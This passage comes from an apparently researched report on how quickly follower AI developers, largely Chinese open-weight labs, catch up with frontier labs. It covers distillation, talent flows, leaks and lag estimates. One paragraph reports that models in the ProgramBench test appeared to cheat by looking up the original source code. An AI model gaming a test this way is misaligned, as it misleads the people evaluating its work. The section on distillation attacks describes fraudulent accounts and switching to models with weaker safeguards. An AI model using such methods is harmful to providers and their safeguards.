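- They stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because nobody had recorded the compute such models use while they think. They therefore miss much of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4.
- For the largest closed models, the compute figures are outsiders' guesses. The main pattern survives without them.
- The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise. OpenAI's advantage comes out at about tenfold, but the data can't rule out that it had none. These are the companies whose secrets rivals would most like to have.
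- The compute figures exclude experiments. A method that took a billion dollars of failed runs to find appears in the equation as pure efficiency.

For ordinary language models up to early 2025, a follower at the frontier was probably limited more by its budget than by a lack of knowledge. The study is much weaker evidence about 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve unusually quickly for reasons the company has not published.

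### Do small developers catch up in the end?

At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, another 5,000-fold increase in compute would raise the best score only from 85% to about 99%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that such diminishing returns will eventually let small developers almost catch up with the leaders, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster.

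Their argument uses a model's loss. Suppose two developers start level, with a loss $L_0$ above the lowest possible value. Efficiency improves $g$-fold a year for both, and the leader also increases its budget $k$-fold a year. After $t$ years the gap between them is

$$\Delta L = L_0\left[g^{-\alpha t} - (gk)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly loss falls as compute rises. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close.

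The gap can take a long time to close, though. For example, if $g = 3$, $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.154$, halving the loss takes 90 times the compute, and the gap widens for four and a half years, to 18% of $L_0$. It is still 12% after ten years and 3% after twenty, by which time the leader would be spending a million times as much as the follower. No company could keep that up, so the leader's budget would have to grow more slowly long before then, and the gap would close sooner.

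A small gap in loss may also come with a large gap in something people care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three of the original researchers, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. Scores with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, must converge, but many measures without a limit don't.

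Suppose the small developer's model makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task, the leader's makes one in 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the small developer's model succeeds 90% of the time and the leader's 99%. The longest task each can complete half the time is about 69 steps for the small developer's model and 693 for the leader's. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates on the ten-step task become 99% and 99.9%. Most customers would hardly notice that difference, but the leader's model can still handle tasks ten times as long as the small developer's can.

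The best chess programs keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat a human doesn't need the best program. Similarly, someone who wants to do harm may not need the best AI model if the harm only requires a fixed level of ability, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a weapon. But if an attacker has to get past a defender with a better model, the gap between their models matters.

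Convergence also requires the small developer to keep receiving some of the field's improvements. Convergence would take longer if leaders shared less, but Fogelson and colleagues note that it would fail only if shared progress stopped altogether.

### AI agents that rebuild software

AI agents are reducing the cost of skilled work, starting with programming. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in a standard coding test fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025.

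Rebuilding an existing program is a closer parallel to reproducing an AI advance. In *MirrorCode*, a test Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, an agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and must write a new one that gives exactly the same output. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At an assumed $2,000 a week, the engineer would cost $4,000 to $34,000.

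The same model scored 56% on the whole test, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the test's developers as saying the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The original programs are open source, so the agents may have seen the code in training. Memory probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did remember.

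*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, asking nine models to rebuild 200 programs with a limit of six hours each. In May, no model finished any of them, and the best passed 95% of the checks on only 3% of the programs, at an average cost of $3.81. Scores have since risen. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports 84% to 93% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, though this is presumably the share of checks passed, not programs finished. When Yang and colleagues let four of the models use the internet, three of them appeared to cheat on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original code, which is easier than working it out.

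Hobbyists have taken on larger jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how Maurice Heumann used a team of agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 commercial video game. After three months they had rebuilt 99% of its functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. He put the cost at about €1,200 in monthly subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 at the per-token prices developers pay. Such work used to take volunteers years. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that AI was still too expensive for its quality in early 2026, and that newer models are better and cheaper.

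Heumann's agents spent their first month writing readable code that did the wrong thing, and assigning a second agent to review it didn't prevent this. The work succeeded only after he added an automatic comparison of each function with the original game. A company trying to reproduce a rival's training method has no check this convenient. It can query the rival's model if there is hosted access, but it has to train a model to find out whether a change to its own method works.

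If compute is 57% to 70% of a developer's spending, agents that did everything else for free would cut the total by only 30% to 43%. Agents could save more by discovering cheaper ways to train, but the leaders have the same agents or better ones, and more chips to run them on. Agents could probably now write in a few weeks much of the training code that took EleutherAI's volunteers more than a year, but the volunteers would still need someone to lend them the chips.

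## How rivals learn what was not published

Even if a company publishes nothing, rivals can piece its methods together from hints, train their own models on its product's answers, or hire staff who know how the product works. They can also get hold of the company's files, for example by breaking into its computers.

### Public hints

The academics who built RoseTTAFold came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in seven months, working from only its broad design. Everything else they needed was available, including a public database of known protein structures. A public contest had shown how accurate AlphaFold 2 was, so the team knew what to aim for. Training took 64 chips for four weeks, which would cost about $86,000 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about twice as much compute, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

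A company with plenty of chips can act on hints much sooner. Epoch AI has heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic had a reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced the first one. OpenAI had probably finished its model some time before the announcement, so the real lag was probably longer.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The original method used the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose partway through a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "but" 30% and everything else 10%. A student trained on those numbers learns from a single example that both words are reasonable. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the word the model outputs, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. The researcher Nathan Lambert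 says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the current practice is better described as training on synthetic data.

The developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

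DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher. It generated 800,000 samples, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens, and trained several small open models on them, including four from Alibaba's Qwen family. The samples were ordinary text, so an outsider who could see R1's reasoning could have done the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that *DeepSeek-R1* reports on hard competition mathematics (AIME), easier mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

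| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not disclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

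The largest student lost fairly little of R1's performance. Smaller students remained good at easier mathematics but lost most of R1's other abilities. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on programming. Its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but lower in science and programming, so judging it by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate its overall ability.

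Distillation also improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far more than reinforcement learning without a teacher did. After DeepSeek put the base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47 on AIME, the score the ByteDance team set out to match. When the same base model learned from R1's answers instead, it scored 72.6. But someone had to train R1 first, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond the best existing models will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

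### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size across several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger one only 56% of the time.

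Even when a model trains on fewer tokens, generating those tokens can take a lot of computing power. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in Interconnects that the team used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data. A company that buys answers from a rival's hosted model doesn't need its own chips to generate them, which is one reason the practice appeals to developers who can't get enough chips.

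Several things limit what a student can gain:

- Very small students lose too much. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad abilities.
- Developers may tune a student for particular tests, so that it does worse in general use. OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts.
- The leader can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers.
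- Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts at a task. Generating them is most of the cost, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

Reinforcement learning is becoming more important. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training, the stages after pretraining, used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and was on course to use 55% by late 2026. Reinforcement learning is one of those stages, so a rival that copies another model's answers still has to build and pay for a growing part of the work. Lambert adds that training on a given teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

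### The allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the US Congress. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

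| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, shown them Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training.

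None of the three companies had responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In July, a White House official claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Moonshot had issued no statement two days later, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China's foreign ministry did respond, attributing the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026). After American agencies issued a joint advisory in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

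The ministry is right that American companies distil too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says it objects to doing it covertly, on an industrial scale and through fraud.

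To support its allegations, Anthropic says it matched account data to named researchers and senior staff at the companies, and that other providers saw some of the same activity. Outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it used the February allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Still, the claims are detailed, and it would be surprising if developers short of chips had ignored such a cheap source of training data. The claim about Kimi K3 is weaker. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers complained of a lack of evidence for it. Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign in September says that most of the relayed requests went to its Opus models, and does not mention Fable.

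It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That was enough to matter, since a comparable stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens at the same length. Lambert thought their effect would be negligible, but they might have helped with a narrow skill, since 4 billion tokens was enough to distil R1 into the Qwen models.

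Sokhansanj argued in July that DeepSeek had built one of China's strongest models with very little distillation from Claude. The September figures weaken that argument, although they mostly concern later activity, and a count of exchanges is a poor measure of what a model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial even to the accused companies' post-training.

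Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals can start collecting a model's answers on the day it is released, though training on them takes longer.

### What providers have done about it

Providers have responded by looking for groups of accounts that behave like one customer and sharing what they find with other companies. They also ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. Finally, they hide the model's reasoning, or show only a summary of it, because distillers want the reasoning most.

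In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that the amount of harvested data had fallen by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its filter wrongly flagged fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic also charged some persistent abusers for blocked requests and gave up significant revenue, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

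The fall is Anthropic's own estimate, and Anthropic can't count the exchanges it fails to detect. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards hindered Z.ai's attempts to copy the model's computer security skills, Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One provider's defences may therefore do little to prevent distillation unless other providers match them.

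Defenses against copying also hurt honest users. Google's Gemini once showed its reasoning, and outside researchers used it in early work before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Anthropic went further in June 2026, announcing that it would make Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models and would not tell those users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026).

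If distillation was essential to Chinese developers, they should now fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests they may, but the United States tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time. If they do fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

### People who change jobs

Rivals can learn little from a model's answers about how its developer made it. A researcher who worked on it knows which experiments failed, what to try when a training run goes wrong, and which details of the method don't matter. Papers usually describe the version that worked. Since most research compute goes on experiments, someone who remembers the results can save a new employer a lot of money without taking any files. The Glasgow group needed help from a visiting Moscow physicist to get its sapphire measurement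 right, and a researcher who is hired can stay and help for years.

American institutions have kept most of their AI researchers of Chinese origin. Qian cites research that followed 100 of them who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year, and Qian concludes that talent still flows from China to America rather than back.

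Qian gives several reasons. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, have fewer chips for trying out ideas, and offer less contact with frontier work. Based on Epoch AI's salary estimates, the pay gap may be smaller for junior staff. DeepSeek also had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, so fewer people there can learn from new hires.

These figures are good evidence that the United States is not suffering a brain drain. They are much weaker evidence that its secrets are safe, because a single person can carry a method. Losing 13 people out of 100 in six years is about 2.3% a year. If a hundred such researchers all knew the same secret, and each decided independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one would go within a year is

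$$1 - 0.87^{100/6} \approx 90\%$$

This overstates the danger in one respect, since the 13 did not necessarily go to China or join a competitor. But some well-placed people did return to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. The count also misses researchers who stay in America and talk to friends elsewhere, and those who move between American companies, so the figure of 87 doesn't show whether secrets are reaching rivals within America.

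### Leaks and theft

American officials often describe distillation as theft. Sokhansanj disagrees, because a distiller never enters the developer's systems or copies its weights. Anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so it is hard to call them trade secrets. Breaking a provider's terms of service is not usually a crime, though using false identities or other means to evade a ban may be. Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence of that in July. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted such reasoning.

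The best-known leaks of model weights did not require a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Sharing weights with selected people is risky because any one of them can make the weights public. If 1,000 people have a copy and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63%.

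Most prosecutions have involved stolen methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a company in China. American companies also lose secrets to each other. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and later ran Uber's, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their designs, but not into the systems that held the models.

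A thief with the weights can use the model at once. They can also distil it using its full probabilities and reasoning, and no provider can cut off their access. But the weights don't show how to build the next model, so they lose value as the leader develops better ones. Stolen methods are useful for every later model, but only to somebody with the staff and compute to train one.

Weights are probably easier to guard than methods. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, and a company can keep a file that large in a few places and watch for large transfers. A useful method may fit in a paragraph, and the people who need it for their work will remember it.

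### Which routes help followers catch up

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or use their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a route makes the follower's compute $e_F$ times as effective and the leader's $e_L$ times, a tenfold gap becomes

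$$10 \times \frac{e_L}{e_F}$$

Suppose a leading developer has ten times as much compute as a follower. If both learn a method that triples the value of their compute, the gap is still tenfold. But if distillation makes the follower four times as efficient and does nothing for the leader, the gap falls to 2.5 times.

Followers probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips may push them to take risks on efficient methods, but leaders can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer and the first reasoning models.

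Leading and smaller AI companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's researchers. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while others leave universities and small companies for the leaders. Leaders clustered around San Francisco may also gain the most from informal talk. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. This effect is modest, though it isn't directly comparable with a gap in compute.

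Distillation and stolen weights favour followers much more clearly, because a leader has little to learn from a generally weaker model. Neither is enough to put a follower ahead of the leader, but a follower that has caught up needs only one good invention of its own to take the lead.

A leader willing to give up customers can also prevent distillation more easily than it can stop its staff from talking. Anthropic found no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public.

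## How long followers take to match the leaders

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, its strongest rival, had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later but didn't announce it for another year, so the gap looked like a year and a half to the public. Outsiders such as university researchers first got the weights of an equally good model when Meta shared OPT, 23 months after GPT-3 was announced.

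The wait for open weights was much shorter with reasoning models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI released only a preview of o1 that month and the full version in December. On one set of tests, R1 never caught up with o1, and no other open model had done so eleven months after the announcement. Four months is therefore the right figure for the release of a capable open reasoning model, but too short for matching o1 at everything.

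### What a lag measures

A capability lag is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now. Let $L(t)$ be the best score that any leader's released model has reached by date $t$, and $F(t)$ the follower's best score. Then

$$F(t) = L(t-\ell), \qquad g = L(t) - F(t), \qquad F(t+c) = L(t)$$

where $\ell$ is the lag, $g$ is the gap in scores, and $c$ is the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

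Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example that is easy to check by hand. It uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The first proprietary model to reach 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The lag on the day of release was therefore

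$$29 + 31 + 4 = 64 \text{ days}$$

counting the rest of September, all of October and four days of November. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The best proprietary model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which made the score gap 31 points.

Until somebody releases a better open model, the lag grows by one day every day, whatever the leaders do. Kimi's lag on 3 December would have been 93 days even if Fable 5.2 had scored 500. The score gap, however, grows only when a leader releases a better model.

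Score gaps are also hard to compare because each index has its own scale. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open models scored 54 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, a gap of 6 points. Raschka used a different index, so the 31-point gap it showed in December doesn't mean the gap had grown fivefold.

Catch-up time depends on the follower's speed as well as the leader's. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. They use data from METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in human working hours. Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind. It also estimated that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The closed models were thus ahead by

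$$\frac{4.4}{5.5} = 0.8$$

of a doubling, and open models would cover that distance in $0.8 \times 3.9 \approx 3.1$ months. With these figures the catch-up time is shorter than the lag. It would be longer if the open models were the slower ones, or if they slowed down once the leaders stopped giving them anything new to copy.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's general estimate is that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

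This lag would be longer without the word "significantly." The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the data. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate.

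Several groups have measured computer security skills separately, because a follower that can break into other people's systems is an obvious danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also tested them on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a model nearly seven months older.

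AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, which slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is. In the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the best closed models in security. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underrated both slightly.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a security version of its index. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months in *SoK*, a review of AI systems that find and fix software vulnerabilities. They fitted one line to the open models that had set records on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 and another to the closed models that had done so, then measured the gap in time between the lines.

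A forum analysis from around May 2026 measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 17 varied benchmarks. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed each mark on a benchmark, usually set every five percentage points, until an open model passed the same mark. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

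| Estimate | Date | Measure | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | Best open-weight models, January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Forum analysis | About May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis | About May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8 to 10 months |
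| AISI | July 2026 | Security tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Security index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | November 2026 | 12 security benchmarks | Record-setting open-weight models since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
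| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, on the day of release | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | 95, 64 and 175 days |

For most of this period, the lag for open models has also been the lag for Chinese open models. The forum analysis's results since mid-2024 hardly changed when it counted only Chinese open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on Raschka's list, reached the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 almost six months later, which put it about three months behind Moonshot's model. But Chinese companies also keep some strong models closed, and the table does not cover those.

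The table also mostly covers very large models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

One model can have quite different lags on different tests. Raschka puts Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024. Epoch AI, which used other benchmarks and counted small differences as ties, rated the same model level with the best closed one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lbath and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months in security.

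Followers appear further behind in a ranking by users' votes. On Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, no Chinese model was in the top 20 in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best of them, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, was 22nd, clearly below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. By this measure the Chinese models were more than nine months behind. But the votes reflect taste as well as ability, and they separate the leaders poorly. Opus 4.6 was level with Fable 5.2, although Anthropic has released several stronger models since February.

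Comparing models across years is also difficult because a benchmark can't be used to distinguish good models once they all do well on it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history of open models into eras, starting with the handful of benchmarks that were used to measure the best models in 2023.

#### Training aimed at the tests

The forum analysis found a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because developers of open models have trained for the public benchmarks. They may have trained their models on similar questions, or failed to remove the benchmark questions from the training data. Epoch AI likewise lists weaker results on private tests as a reason to think that its own estimate is too short. Developers can also train models for the style of a private test, so the lag in everyday work may be even longer.

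There are also innocent explanations. People who run private tests want to keep their questions secret, so they often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model. If that company has set the model up badly, the score falls. Some closed models may also have had an advantage on "private" tests, because OpenAI had access to part of one such test, and sending questions to a hosted model exposes them to its developer. These effects would exaggerate the lag, but they are unlikely to account for all of a difference of about four months.

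Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of tests can matter. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Interconnects reports that K3 came second on an independent index run by Vals AI. By early September it was tenth on that firm's Vals Index v2, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Some of that drop is due to newer rivals such as Claude Opus 5, which was by then first.

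#### Which dates to count from

Almost all of these estimates measure the time between releases, and a release date doesn't show when the developer finished the model. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year. If a leader typically holds its models for three months before release and a follower holds its models for one month, the real lag is two months longer than the measured one. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out.

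For open models, the lag also depends on whether it is measured to the announcement or to the release of the weights. RedMonk found that the delay between the two has been growing, and that developers now give commercial reasons for it more often than safety reviews. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1, longer than the 71 days by which Raschka found Llama 3.1 trailing. Using announcement dates makes followers look quicker, but anyone who wants to run the model on their own machines has to wait for the weights.

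Lbath and colleagues also measured the lag in security by comparing the dates of documented uses. An open-weight system first found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software without human help about 10 months after the first system of any kind did. Doing so with an expert's accuracy took open-weight systems nearly 14 months. These figures are upper limits, because a model may have had the ability before somebody tried it on real software and published the result.

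#### Models that nobody can buy

Most of these comparisons use generally released models as the frontier. Epoch AI points out that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which is another reason its estimate of the lag may be too short.

The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026. AISI found that it made one of the largest jumps in security skills AISI had recorded. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months later. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 produced complete, working attacks on browser software in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Counting only generally available models excludes Mythos Preview from the frontier and may give a lag shorter than four months. A measurement that used information from inside the companies might give a longer lag,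 since Anthropic had the model before its partners did.

### The trend through December 2026

Whether the gap is growing depends a lot on where the comparison starts. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, measured the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It peaked at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by the middle of 2026. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks.

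Mozilla's record of score gaps shows the same turning point as the forum analysis. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August, almost nothing in February 2025, and 3.3 points in Mozilla's July 2026 report.

Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag are weak evidence of a trend. It estimated 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. But the plausible range for the earlier figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages somewhat differently.

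The strongest evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from security. AISI first measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, then found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. But it warned that this did not mean open models would soon repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in security at its release, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's longer figure in October came from different tests, so it does not show that the gap had widened again. The estimate by Lbath and colleagues covers the whole period since 2024, so it would miss a recent change in either direction.

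In July 2026 the followers seemed to be closing in. Interconnects expected Kimi K3 to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. Mozilla's growth rates pointed the same way. If they had held, open models would have drawn level with closed ones after

$$\frac{0.8}{1/3.9 - 1/5.5} \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

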